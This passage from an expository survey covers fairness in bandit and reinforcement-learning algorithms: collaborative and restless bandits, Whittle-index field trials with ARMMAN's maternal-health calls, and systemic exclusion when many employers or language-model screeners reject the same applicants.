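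Another approach minimises the regret of the worst-off group. *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits* (Blanchard and Goyal, 2025) presents an algorithm, Col-UCB, that keeps this regret within logarithmic factors of the best possible. In the two-group example, the long-run regrets, in multiples of ln T, are as follows.

| How the groups learn | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
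| Separately | 4.00 | 2.86 | 6.86 |
| Together, lowest total | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Together, Nash bargaining | 2.98 | 1.43 | 4.41 |
| Together, best for the worst-off group | 2.33 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

Under Nash bargaining, B takes on about a quarter of the tests and total regret rises by 10%. In the 3,000-round simulation, total regret rose by 4.7%.

Equalising the regrets can leave a group worse off than it would be alone, which the table does not show. If drug 3 had a benefit of 1.0 instead of 0.7, B alone would need only 2 ln T tests and would lose 2.0 × ln T. The policy that is best for the worst-off group would make each group lose 2.67 × ln T, so B would do better to leave. Under Nash bargaining, no group does worse than it would alone, which matters if groups can refuse to take part.

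The benefit of pooling records depends on how far the groups' options overlap. According to Blanchard and Goyal, pooling does not help if no option is open to more than one group. If G groups all have the same K options, pooling over T rounds reduces the worst group's regret from order √(KT) to order √(KT/G). With ten options, 25 groups and 10,000 rounds, regret falls from about 316 to 63, ignoring constants. In the least favourable arrangements between these extremes, pooling does not help much until more than about √T groups can try each option, or 100 groups in this example. A group with a good option of its own loses a lot whenever it tests a poor one for another group.

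Baek and Farias describe the loss from their fair policy as small, which is true in many cases but not all. When they drew each group's options at random, the policy typically gave up 7% of the savings from pooling when there were three groups and 1.5% when there were fifty. When one group could use every option and each of the others only two, it typically gave up a third of the savings with three groups and half with fifty.

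They also studied a real medical problem, choosing a dose of the blood thinner warfarin. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Using data on 5,700 patients, the learner chose between a low, medium and high dose. They label the three racial groups in the data A, B and C. The figures are again multiples of ln T, and they count the wrong doses that patients get because the learner is still learning.

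| How the groups learn | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 25.6 | 74.8 | 78.6 | 179.1 |
| Together, lowest total | 1.9 | 5.6 | 71.1 | 78.6 |
| Together, Nash bargaining | 0.0 | 25.4 | 54.0 | 79.4 |

Groups B and C would have had almost the same regret alone, but under the policy with the lowest total regret, B saves 69 and C saves less than 8. Nash bargaining more than triples C's saving and raises total regret by only 1%. When Baek and Farias divided the patients by age instead, the change was smaller and reduced the total savings by about 6%.

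Baek and Farias calculated this result and did not run a trial. They fitted a model to the whole dataset, treated it as the truth, and computed how each policy would divide the burden in the very long run. The result is fair only in the bargaining sense. Group C still bears more than twice the regret of group B, and group A does no testing, because the method divides the gains from cooperation but does not correct the differences the groups started with. Baek and Farias say that unequal access to good options is a separate problem, which would remain even if the learner knew everything.

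### When more data makes a group worse off

In these examples, the worst outcome for a group under the lowest-total policy is that it gains nothing in the long run. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018) showed in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* that over a run of fixed length, the presence of another group can leave a group worse off.

Their example is a navigation service that sends drivers over one of two bridges. The majority, 95% of drivers, can reach only the top bridge. One in twenty minority drivers can take either bridge, and the rest can reach only the bottom one. A UCB-type learner sends the drivers who can take either over whichever bridge it has less data on. If it serves everyone, it has more data on the top bridge and sends them over the bottom one. If it serves only the minority, it has more data on the bottom bridge and sends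 them over the top one.

When the top bridge is slightly better, the minority's regret therefore stays below a constant if the service ignores the majority but grows in proportion to √T if it serves both groups. When the bottom bridge is better, the majority's presence reduces the minority's regret by the same amount. Raghavan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always match the better of the two outcomes, because it cannot reliably tell which bridge is better in a run of that length.

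The harm in this example is tiny. The two bridges differ by only 1/√T, and only one driver in 400 has a choice, so with a million drivers the minority can lose at most 2.5 units of reward in total. Baek and Farias call the example somewhat pathological because the gap between the bridges shrinks as the run gets longer. They show that if the gap stays fixed and the run goes on forever, the presence of another group never does harm. The example shows that more data does not always help everyone, but it gives little reason to expect large losses.

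Raghavan and colleagues also found that the harm nearly disappears if people's circumstances vary a little at random and the service uses greedy choice. The minority then does as well, up to logarithmic factors, as under any algorithm run on either population. Greedy choice also never gives a user a worse-looking option for the sake of later users.

### Two meanings of "multi-agent"

*Fair Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Hossain, Micha and Shah, 2021) uses "agents" to mean the people whom one decision affects, not several decision-makers. For example, a company picks a policy, and each employee gets a different benefit from it.

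Suppose four of ten employees benefit only from policy 1 and six only from policy 2. A learner that maximises total benefit eventually chooses policy 2 every time. Hossain and colleagues instead maximise the product of the employees' expected benefits, which means choosing policy 1 in 40% of rounds and policy 2 in 60%. Their UCB variant learns such a division. Its regret, the shortfall in the product, is of order √T over T rounds, which is the best possible rate in T.

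In *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026) give each of N people control of 1/N of the probability, which goes to that person's favourite option. If a third policy gave all ten employees 90% of the benefit of their favourite, the product rule would choose it every time, while the procedural rule would never choose it and keep the 40/60 split. Caiata and colleagues accept such losses to give everyone an equal say, and prove that this kind of fairness is incompatible with fairness of outcomes.

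Both rules need a single learner that sets the probability of choosing each option and sees how each choice turned out for everyone. Twenty employers who each assess the same job-seeker have no shared set of probabilities to divide, and none of them sees the others' results.

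## When decisions change the people decided about

In the models so far, a decision gives one person a result and the learner some information, but it doesn't change the people who arrive next. Many real decisions change the people they concern. A first loan can give a borrower a credit record, which makes her a better prospect for the next loan, while a refusal leaves her without a record. Reinforcement learning handles such cases by adding states to the bandit problem. A state describes whatever matters for future decisions, and the learner's choices affect which state comes next. A bandit problem is the special case with one state.

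Suppose Dana has almost no credit record, and each year a bank decides whether to lend to her. While her record is thin, a loan loses the bank $100 on average, but it has a 50% chance of giving her an established record. From then on she earns the bank $200 a year. Her record is the state, and a policy is a rule that sets the probability of lending in each state. The bank values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, so its discount factor, γ, is 0.9.

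The long-run value of an action in a state, written Q\*(s, a), is the total discounted reward from taking that action now and choosing as well as possible afterwards. Once Dana has an established record, lending to her has a long-run value of 200 / (1 − 0.9) = $2,000. While her record is thin, the value is about $1,455 for lending and about $1,309 for refusing, because a bank that refuses this year can still lend next year. A bank that considered only this year's reward would refuse her every time.

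### Fairness judged by the long run

The first attempt to extend δ-fairness to states came from Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must satisfy the following in every state s and every round, where p(a) is the chance it gives to action a:

p(a) ≥ p(a′) whenever Q\*(s, a) ≥ Q\*(s, a′)

An action might be recruiting from one group of applicants rather than another, and a firm's choices may change who applies later. Jabbari and colleagues decided against judging actions by their immediate reward, because that would forbid any short-term sacrifice. Under that rule, the bank could not favour lending to Dana.

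As in the one-state case, a decision-maker that knows the values loses nothing by following the rule. With many states, though, learning those values can take an extremely long time.

Jabbari and colleagues show this with a chain of states. In each state the learner can go right to the next state or left back to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5 except the last, which gives either 0.5 or 1. If the last state gives 0.5, all actions are equally good, and a fair learner must always choose left or right with equal probability. The learner cannot rule this out until it has reached the last state, so until then it has to choose that way at every step.

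With 20 states, getting from one end to the other takes 19 moves to the right in a row. A learner that chooses each move by coin flip does this about once in 524,288 attempts. An attempt lasts about two steps on average, so the learner needs about a million steps, compared with 19 for one free to keep going right.

The arithmetic holds for a chain of any length, but the formal theorem covers only chains with at least 2,500 states, or at least 84,100 when γ = 0.9. For chains that long, the number of steps needed grows like kⁿ, where n is the number of states and k the number of actions. Without the fairness rule, standard methods need a number of steps only polynomial in n.

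With a single state, a similar rule raised regret in Zhang and Wang's setting only from order log T to order (log T)². Choosing at random among a bandit's arms is wasteful, but it produces data on all of them. In the chain, however, random choices keep returning the learner to the start, far from where it could learn the one fact it needs.

### Tolerating small mistakes

Jabbari and colleagues tried relaxing the rule in two ways. One lets the chances of choosing equally good actions differ by a small amount. With a gap of ten percentage points, the learner can go right 55% of the time and crosses the 20 states once in about 86,000 attempts. The time needed still grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

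The other relaxation, approximate-action fairness, forbids the learner from favouring one action over another only if the favoured action's long-run value is lower by more than a tolerance α. The learner no longer has to settle exact ties, and the time it needs becomes polynomial in the number of states.

The Fair-E³ algorithm adapts an existing method that steers towards states it has little data on. Fair-E³ treats a state as known once it has tried enough random sequences of actions from there to estimate the long-run value of each action. In an unknown state, it acts at random for as many steps as matter under its discount factor. In a known state, it discards every action whose estimated value is more than α below the best. It uses the remaining actions to head for an unknown state if it is likely to reach one soon, and otherwise to collect reward.

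The time needed still grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the learner cares about. With two actions, the exponential factor is about 1,000 at γ = 0.9 and about 10³⁰ at γ = 0.99. Jabbari and colleagues proved that every approximately fair learner needs exponential time of this kind, because an action whose consequences it hasn't seen might be much better or much worse than the alternative. Fair learning is therefore slowest for the decision-makers who care most about the future, including any lender patient enough to invest in someone like Dana.

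The polynomial guarantee is also of little practical use. For 20 states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and tolerances of 0.1 for both fairness and performance, the bound is at least 10²⁹ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with a million for coin-tossing. It falls below the coin-tossing figure only at about 110 states, where both exceed 10³². Jabbari and colleagues did not try to optimise the bound, so a better analysis might reduce it a lot.

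### Whose long run?

Q\* measures the decision-maker's reward, as merit does in the one-state case, so a denial that harms someone can be fair under this definition. Suppose Dana's bank is impatient, with γ = 0.4. Lending then has a long-run value of −$33 and refusing has a value of 0, so the bank can fairly refuse her for ever. A bank with γ above 0.5 must not favour refusing her over lending. Dana's prospects are the same at both banks, and neither calculation includes what an established record would be worth to her. If she would move to a cheaper bank as soon as she had a good record, even the patient bank could fairly refuse her.

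The definition can also rule out a decision that protects someone. If a bank expects a borrower to default but would profit by seizing her house, lending has the higher long-run value. A bank that favoured refusing her for her own good would break the rule.

Another weakness is that the rule compares only the actions available in the current state. Suppose years of refusals push Dana into expensive debt, so that any loan to her, now or later, would lose money. Refusing her is then the better action, and so fair under the rule, even though the bank's earlier refusals helped put her in debt. Jabbari and colleagues leave open whether a guarantee could apply across time without a large loss of performance. They also acknowledge that the rule allows a learner to favour group A whenever A is better and toss a coin whenever B is better, which they call "conditional discrimination".

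*Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (Deng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) instead requires fairness between groups at every step. Under this rule, later benefits cannot justify a gap between groups today. The rule may also forbid some useful short-term sacrifices.

### People who change while they wait

People's circumstances also change when nobody does anything for them. ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends recorded health advice by phone to pregnant women and new mothers, many of whom gradually stop listening. Health workers can phone some of them to encourage them to keep listening, but have time to call only a small share each week. The restless bandit, which Peter Whittle introduced in 1988, models this kind of problem. Each woman is an arm with her own state, listening or not listening, which can change every week whether or not anyone calls her.

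Finding the best schedule for thousands of people is computationally intractable, so planners use a score called the Whittle index. A woman's index is the smallest extra reward for not calling her this week that would make not calling her as good as calling her. The planner calls the women with the highest scores.

Suppose that each week 10% of listeners stop and, without a call, 10% of non-listeners start again. A call raises that second chance to 50% for women like Asha and 30% for women like Bela, and has no effect on listeners. With a discount factor of 0.9, having a woman listen this week rather than not is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 3.57 weeks of listening in the long run. When they are not listening, Asha's index is 0.9 × 0.4 × 3.57 = 1.29 and Bela's is 0.9 × 0.2 × 3.57 = 0.64.

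Now suppose there are 1,000 women like Asha, 1,000 like Bela and 100 calls a week. Even if all the calls go to Asha's group, about 300 of its members are not listening in a typical week. So the planner never runs out of people with a higher index than Bela, and nobody in Bela's group ever gets a call, although a call would triple a member's chance of starting to listen again.

Li and Varakantham (2022), in *Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, found the same pattern in a simulation with 100 people, ten interventions per step and 1,000 steps. About half the people never got an intervention, while 30% got more than 50 each. Herlihy, Prins and colleagues (2021), in *Planning to Fairly Allocate*, note that the leading methods based on the Whittle index either ignore fairness between people or encourage it without guaranteeing it. Li and Varakantham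 also point out that neglect can reinforce itself, because someone who goes without help may fall into a state where help makes little difference, which lowers her index further.

### Minimum calls and equal outcomes

One remedy is to guarantee everyone a minimum chance of being chosen. ProbFair, a method by Herlihy and colleagues, does this and then maximises total reward within the budget. But a minimum chance guarantees little when calls are scarce. A woman with only a 2% chance of a call each week has a 59% chance of receiving none in six months.

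Li and Varakantham guarantee each person a minimum number of interventions in every period of a given length. The planner follows the index until someone is about to miss the minimum, then gives her the place of the lowest-ranked person on the list. They prove that waiting until the last moment is optimal under certain conditions, roughly when an intervention does more good the longer it has been since the last one. In their simulation, a minimum of two interventions in every 50 steps uses 200 of the 500 available.

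*Towards Soft Fairness in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Li and Varakantham, 2022) uses the value-based rule, which forbids the planner from favouring one person over another if choosing the other has a higher long-run value. The rule alone does not help Bela, because calling Asha has a higher long-run value. The paper's algorithm helps Bela only because it turns values into chances of being called using softmax, a formula that never gives anyone a chance of zero.

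An equal minimum can also waste help on people who don't need it. *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Killian, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes a diabetes programme with a few blood-sugar monitors to send out. One group of patients improves quickly with a monitor, another improves more slowly, and a third improves without one. Maximising the total outcome neglects the slower group, while giving everyone an equal chance sends some monitors to people who would improve anyway. Killian and colleagues therefore compare outcomes between groups, maximising either the average outcome of the worst-off group or the product of the groups' outcomes.

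In the example with Asha and Bela, the long-run numbers of listeners are as follows.

| How the 100 calls are split | Calls to Asha's group | Calls to Bela's group | Listeners like Asha | Listeners like Bela | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calls | 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Whittle index | 100 | 0 | 700 | 500 | 1,200 |
| A fifth reserved for Bela's group | 80 | 20 | 660 | 520 | 1,180 |
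| Best for the worse-off group | 33 | 67 | 567 | 567 | 1,133 |

Maximising the product would still give every call to Asha's group, because 700 × 500 is more than 567 × 567. The product protects a group from ending up with almost nothing, and Bela's group has 500 listeners even without calls. If the planner instead multiplied the two groups' gains from the calls, as Baek and Farias do with groups of patients, each group would get 50 calls.

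In one of Killian and colleagues' simulations, with 100 people and 20 interventions per round, maximising the worst-off group's outcome made outcomes 20 times more balanced than the index did, with almost no loss in total. With 33 interventions, the total was noticeably lower because this policy kept giving interventions to groups that hardly respond. In a simulated maternal-health programme, the equitable policies reduced the total by at most 15% and made outcomes two to four times more balanced.

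These group methods require the planner to know in advance who belongs to which group, as *Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) notes, and women within a group can still go without calls. Killian and colleagues also assume that the planner knows how each person would respond. Verma, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Group Fairness in Predict-Then-Optimize Settings for Restless Bandits*, drop that assumption and learn the responses and each group's budget together. They report much better equity with little loss in total reward on synthetic and real data. *Outcome-Fair Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Stochastic Deadline Scheduling* (2026) proposes a version of the index that accounts for fairness of outcomes when scheduling tasks with deadlines.

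### The calls in India

The index rule has been tested in field trials. In *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 23,003 women in ARMMAN's programme into three groups of about 7,668. The first group got no extra calls. In the second, health workers called women in order of enrolment, and in the third they called the women with the highest Whittle index. The second and third groups each received about 225 calls a week for seven weeks. All the women still got the recorded messages and could ask for a call.

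Each week the researchers counted how far the number of listeners had fallen below its starting level, and they added up these drops over the seven weeks. The total was 1,944 in the group without extra calls. Calling by the index reduced the total by 622, or 32%, and calling in order of enrolment reduced it by 101, or 5%. The index's advantage over no calls was statistically significant (p = 0.044), but its advantage over calling in order was less certain (p = 0.098).

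The index did better by being selective. The researchers had sorted women into 40 clusters by predicted behaviour, using details such as age, education and income. The index chose women from only four clusters in the first week and seven in the second, while calling in order reached 20. All the women the index chose in the first week had stopped listening, compared with 64% of those called in order. By week seven, 31% of the non-listeners chose by the index were listening again, compared with 14% of the non-listeners called in order.

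Calling in order, the closest thing in this trial to giving everyone an equal turn, lost about five-sixths of the index's estimated benefit. That is much more than the loss in simulations of equitable policies, although those policies still choose people by index within each group. At 225 calls a week, it would also take about 34 weeks to call all 7,668 women once, with no calls left over for those who would benefit most.

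ARMMAN has used SAHELI, a system built on this method, since April 2022, and it has reached more than 350,000 mothers. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reviews the five-year project. In a later trial with 9,000 women, the group without calls had 1,765 drops. Choosing calls with an index based on a model trained to predict the women's behaviour accurately prevented 181 of these drops, while using a model trained to choose good calls prevented 560.

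A study of 34,453 women also tested whether the calls changed what women did about their health. Three months after the due date, interviewers who did not know which group a woman was in completed 1,554 interviews. Among women the algorithm had picked, 31% of those who got a call said they were still taking calcium, compared with 24% of those who didn't (p = 0.041). For iron tablets the figures were 28% and 23%, a difference that could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.098).

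None of these trials included a guaranteed minimum or an equitable objective. Singh, Tambe and Taneja, in *Towards Fairness Constrained Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, added a penalty to the index when the women it selects differ too much from the whole population, but tested it on existing data. The health survey compared only women whom the algorithm had picked, so it cannot show how the other women fared.

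## Why fair chances at each decision-maker do not add up to fair chances overall

Because ARMMAN's planners decide on every call, they could guarantee each woman a minimum chance of a call and know that it holds overall. A job-seeker may apply to ten employers that each decide separately, and a fairness rule applied to each one does not determine how many will reject her.

Jain and colleagues had this gap in mind when they described reinforcement-learning work on random choice as serving a single decision-maker, whereas they are concerned with people who face many. Their description is too narrow, since rules such as δ-fairness protect applicants, but nearly all of the work does deal with one decision-maker at a time.

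A fairness guarantee constrains the chances that one employer gives its applicants. A person's prospects depend on how all the employers' decisions combine, which the separate chances do not determine.

### One chance in four, ten times over

Suppose ten employers receive the same applicants, and each uses a lottery to pick one in four for interview. Each employer gives every applicant the same chance, so each satisfies δ-fairness with certainty.

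If the employers draw separately, an applicant misses all ten interviews with probability 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%. If they share one draw, the same quarter of the applicants gets every interview and the rest get none. If they cooperated so that four of them each took a different quarter, nobody would miss out.

| How the ten employers draw | Average interviews per applicant | Turned down by all ten | Ratio to separate draws |
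|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 2.5 | 5.6% | 1 |
| One shared draw | 2.5 | 75% | 13.3 |
| Four employers take a quarter each | 2.5 | 0% | 0 |

An employer could not tell from its own records alone which of these arrangements it was part of. In general, if m employers each give everyone a chance p, the share of people who get nothing can be as high as 1 − p and as low as 1 − mp, or zero if 1 − mp is negative.

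This share is the systemic exclusion rate. For N people and m decision-makers it is

systemic exclusion rate = (1/N) Σ_i ( r_i1 × r_i2 × … × r_im )

where r_ij is 1 if decision-maker j turned person i down and 0 otherwise. The product is 1 only for someone whom everybody turned down. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, gave the first formal definition, under the name "systemic failure". They also divided the rate by the product of the decision-makers' separate rejection rates, which gives the last column of the table. With a single decision-maker this ratio is always 1, and they point out that almost all existing measures of fairness are defined for a single model.

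Hedden and Raghavan (2026) note in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that in some systems for matching students with schools, every school breaks ties with the same random ranking of students, while in others each school uses its own ranking. An employer can hand out interviews freely, but Hedden and Raghavan object that if the number of jobs is fixed, the number of people left without one is fixed too.

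### How the best applicant can end up with the worst prospects

Suppose two firms each have one interview to offer, and applicants A, B and C apply to both. Neither firm knows yet who is best, so each gives every applicant a one-in-three chance, as FairBandits would. The two draws are linked so that only three combinations can occur, each equally likely.

| | Firm 1 picks | Firm 2 picks |
|---|---|---|
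| One time in three | A | A |
| One time in three | B | C |
| One time in three | C | B |

Each firm picks each applicant one time in three. But A gets an interview only in the first combination, while B and C both get one in the other two. A therefore has a one in three chance of an interview, and B and C each have a two in three chance, even if A is the best of the three. Both firms are still δ-fair, because neither gave anyone a higher chance than A, but a single employer that gave B twice A's chance would break the rule.

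The systemic exclusion rate does not reveal the problem. On average, an applicant gets neither interview 4/9 of the time, the same as with separate draws, so the ratio of the two rates is 1. With separate draws, however, each of the three applicants would have a 5/9 chance of at least one interview.

The reversal does not depend on the artificial pairing of B and C. Suppose one shared draw decides whether A gets both interviews, and if A loses, each firm draws separately between B and C. A's chance of at least one interview is still one in three, while B and C now have a one in two chance each. The reversal can happen even when each firm openly favours A. If each firm gives A a 40% chance and B and C 30% each, with the draws linked in the same way, A gets at least one interview 40% of the time and B and C 45% each. The weighted lotteries that some people recommend for fairness can therefore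 also reverse the order of applicants' overall chances. An applicant has fewer separate chances when their results at different firms are more closely linked than other applicants' results are.

Three conditions together would prevent such reversals. The employers' draws must be independent, A and B must apply to the same employers, and every employer must rate A's merit at least as high as B's. A's chance of at least one interview is then

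1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_m)

where p₁ to p_m are A's chances at the m employers. A δ-fair employer gives A at least B's chance, so each factor in the product is no larger for A than for B, and A's overall chance is at least as high.

The employers' guarantees also have to hold at the same time. Each guarantee may fail with probability δ, so with ten employers and δ at 0.05, the chance that all ten hold could be as low as 50%. Setting δ to 0.005 raises that minimum to 95% and requires only slightly more interviews. The employer choosing between groups A and B in the earlier example would toss its coin for about 1,090 interviews with each group instead of 965.

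The other conditions are harder to meet. People apply to different places, and δ-fairness compares only those who apply to the same one. Once employers have learned the applicants' merits, someone with a merit of 0.7 who always competes with a rival at 0.9 gets no interviews, while someone with 0.5 who applies elsewhere, against a rival at 0.3, gets every interview. Neither employer has violated δ-fairness.

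When all employers agree about merit, people's chances are in the right order, but exclusion gets worse. Once ten δ-fair employers have learned the same ranking of the same applicants, each may interview the same top quarter. The other 75% then get no interviews, as under the shared draw, and will get none next time unless their merit or their rivals change. If the ten employers wanted entirely unrelated qualities, the exclusion rate would again be 5.6%, but there would be no common order of merit for the guarantees to preserve.

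### Small differences that grow

Even independent draws do not protect every kind of fairness. One kind requires that similar people get similar chances. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved in *Fairness Under Composition* that colleges can each follow this rule, draw independently and consider all the same students, yet together break it for a student's chance of getting into at least one college. They call the rule applied to this combined chance OR fairness.

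Suppose a fairness rule allows two students' chances at each college to differ by at most ten percentage points, and every college gives one student a 20% chance and the other a 10% chance.

| Colleges applied to | First student gets in somewhere | Second student gets in somewhere | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 10 |
| 2 | 36% | 19% | 17 |
| 6 | 74% | 47% | 27 |
| 10 | 89% | 65% | 24 |
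| 22 | 99% | 90% | 9 |

The gap eventually closes, because anyone who applies to enough colleges gets in somewhere. But Dwork and Ilvento expect students to apply to perhaps five or ten, and the gap in this example is widest in that range.

They also found a case in which the rule survives. If everyone already has at least an even chance of getting in somewhere, the rule still holds after adding another college that follows it and gives everyone at least an even chance. The chance of missing out altogether is then the product of two chances of rejection, each no greater than one half, so a difference in either one changes the product by at most half as much. An employer that rejects 95% of applications at the first stage is far from meeting this condition.

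Two groups can also have equal acceptance rates at each employer but unequal chances of being accepted at least once. Dwork and Ilvento describe one group in which everybody has a 75% chance at each employer and another in which half the members have a 100% chance and half have a 50% chance. Both groups average 75% at each employer. After two independent applications, 93.75% of the first group and 87.5% of the second have been accepted at least once, a difference that an auditor checking each employer separately would miss.

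Decision-makers with different aims can also interfere with each other. Suppose a website has room for one advert, and two people are equally qualified for a job. The job advertiser bids for each of them 60% of the time. A seller of household goods bids for the first person 50% of the time and for the second 10%, because the second buys less, and it wins whenever both advertisers bid. The first person then sees the job advert 30% of the time and the second 54%, although the job advertiser treated them identically and the seller had a commercial reason to treat them differently. Dwork and Ilvento proved that for any two such tasks, advertisers who are each fair can produce unfair results together, however the website settles competing bids.

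Correcting the totals for a large group may not help a smaller group within it. If the seller aims at new mothers and the job advertiser responds by bidding more for all women, the extra job adverts go mostly to women who aren't new mothers. Men and women then see equal numbers of job adverts, but new mothers still see few.

### Four million applications and one vendor

These examples show that links between decisions can undo fairness, but they don't show how strong the links are in practice. The best evidence comes from Bommasani and colleagues' 2026 study of the hiring vendor pymetrics. The data cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

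Applicants play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, the vendor trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the relevant role from random players in its database. The model scores each applicant and recommends those above 0.5. On average, 42% of applications score too low to be recommended, and employers are unlikely to look at those any further. The vendor stores the game results and reuses them if the person applies to another of its clients within 330 days.

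Bommasani and colleagues compared how often applicants were rejected from every position they applied to with how often this would happen if the decisions were unrelated. For someone who applied to firms X, Y and Z, the baseline is the product of the three firms' rejection rates. Among people who made four applications, 10% were rejected every time, compared with about 3% if the decisions were unrelated and each firm rejected applicants at the average rate. Among people who made ten applications, 4% were rejected every time, compared with fewer than one in a thousand by the same rough calculation. The observed rate exceeded the baseline at every number of applications.

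Shared models explain little of the excess. The researchers found 42 models that served more than one company, but very few people had applied to two companies that used the same one. The companies mostly used different models, but all the models scored a person's results on largely the same games.

Only 522 people made ten applications, and 4% of them is about 20 people. About 84% of applicants applied only once, so their records can't show repeated rejection. People who get a job stop applying, so those who apply many times are probably the ones employers keep turning down, which would raise the observed rates.

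A simulation avoids this last problem. The researchers sampled 1,000 applicants and had the vendor run its models on all of them, obtaining results for 939 people and 495 models. Everyone passed at least 52 of the models, or 11%. So, at least within the sample, whether someone was rejected by all of the vendor's models they faced depended on where they happened to apply.

Since nobody applies to 495 positions, the researchers also tested a more realistic version. Each person could apply only to models that shared an applicant with a model the person had really faced, which left an average of 145. When people applied to random models from that set, they needed 25 applications before the share who failed everywhere fell below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions had been unrelated. With 939 people, 0.1% is less than one person, so the figure of 25 depends on the few who are hardest to place.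 The person who passed only 11% of the models would have a one-in-three chance of failing everywhere after ten applications to random models, and a 6% chance after 25.

Passing only gets an applicant into the pile that a recruiter reads, so a job would usually take more applications than that.

### Shared software or shared merit

An excess over the baseline does not by itself show that the vendor caused it. Suppose half of all applicants are weaker, and each employer rejects 67% of them and 17% of the others. The average rejection rate is 42%, the same as the vendor's. Even if every employer decides separately, about 10% of people who apply to four employers will be rejected by all of them, as Bommasani and colleagues observed. With the same two groups, only about 1% of people who apply to ten employers would be rejected by all of them, compared with the observed 4%, but a wider spread of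 rejection chances would raise the 1%.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) showed in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* how much the choice of baseline matters when measuring agreement between language models on multiple-choice questions. Earlier researchers had found that models agree more often than their accuracy alone would predict. When Jo and colleagues also accounted for how hard each question is, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less often than predicted.

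Jo and colleagues do not conclude that the models are independent, because they estimated difficulty from the models' own answers. A question that all the models get wrong for a shared reason therefore just looks hard. In a second experiment, they trained 40 closely related models to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. The 40 looked unrelated when compared only with each other, and their similarity showed up only when the researchers added models of other kinds. The researchers also proved that for any pattern of agreement, some sufficiently flexible baseline of independent decisions can reproduce it.

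In hiring, an applicant's lack of merit is analogous to a question's difficulty. If a vendor's score is the only evidence of an applicant's merit, a shared mistake about that applicant can't be distinguished from real unsuitability. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality.

Bommasani and colleagues compared the vendor's data with an experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms between 2019 and 2021. In the experiment, the share of applicants rejected by every firm was close to what would be expected if the firms' decisions were unrelated. Among invented applicants with four applications, 28.9% heard back from nobody, compared with a predicted 33.3%. With 20 applications, the figures were 0.5% and 0.4%. Across all numbers of applications, the differences were well within what chance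 would produce (p = 0.69). Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that the excess of total rejections in the vendor's data may be distinctive of centralised screening.

The experiment is only weak support for this. Kline and colleagues designed the invented applicants to be equally appealing, so the firms had no differences in merit to agree about. Bommasani and colleagues also had to decide which résumés counted as one person, and they matched them on details such as name, race and club memberships. The experiment confirms that the baseline is accurate when many different firms screen equally good applicants. It can't show how often firms without a common vendor would all reject the same real person, because real people differ in merit. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need the vendor's scores and an independent measure of quality, such as later performance at employers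 that didn't use the scores.

Human recruiters can also agree for poor reasons. In their earlier paper, Bommasani and colleagues note that firms with the same needs would choose the same people, and recruiters with the same prejudices would reject the same people. They add that prejudice is unevenly spread. In the experiment by Kline and colleagues, 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in callbacks.

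### What separate decisions would require

*Algorithmic monoculture* is the usual name for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) describes the common worry that a shared algorithm might lock particular applicants out of a whole market. Having employers use different software may not prevent this, because the programs may still make similar decisions.

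In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models from five companies rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated firms that each interview their top quarter of applicants for the same job. With 20 firms choosing at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none, and if all the firms used the same model, 75% would get none. Kim and colleagues accept that some of the 20% may have been poor candidates for any firm. But they also rated some of the résumés themselves, and the models tended to differ from these human ratings in the same direction. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when built by different companies, so firms that all choose the best software available may make more similar decisions.

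*Monoculture or Multiplicity* examined 50 language models on six prediction tasks and found that the models were similar but that few people were rejected by all of them. Rewording the instructions was enough to change a single model's answers somewhat. The exclusion was milder than Kim and colleagues found, perhaps partly because the decisions differed in how selective they were. Similar models shut out far more people when each firm rejects three applicants in four.

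How to reduce the similarity depends on its source. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) found in experiments that models trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. Results were mixed for models adapted from one large general-purpose model, and depended on how developers adapted it. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that employers may not get as much variety as expected by choosing different models from among the many that are about equally accurate.

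In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) worked out how much variety a single dataset can support. If a learner gets a particular person wrong with probability q, then k learners trained on separate samples all get that person wrong with probability q^k. When the learners share one sample, retraining with new random choices can correct mistakes that come from randomness in the training procedure, but not mistakes that come from gaps in the data.

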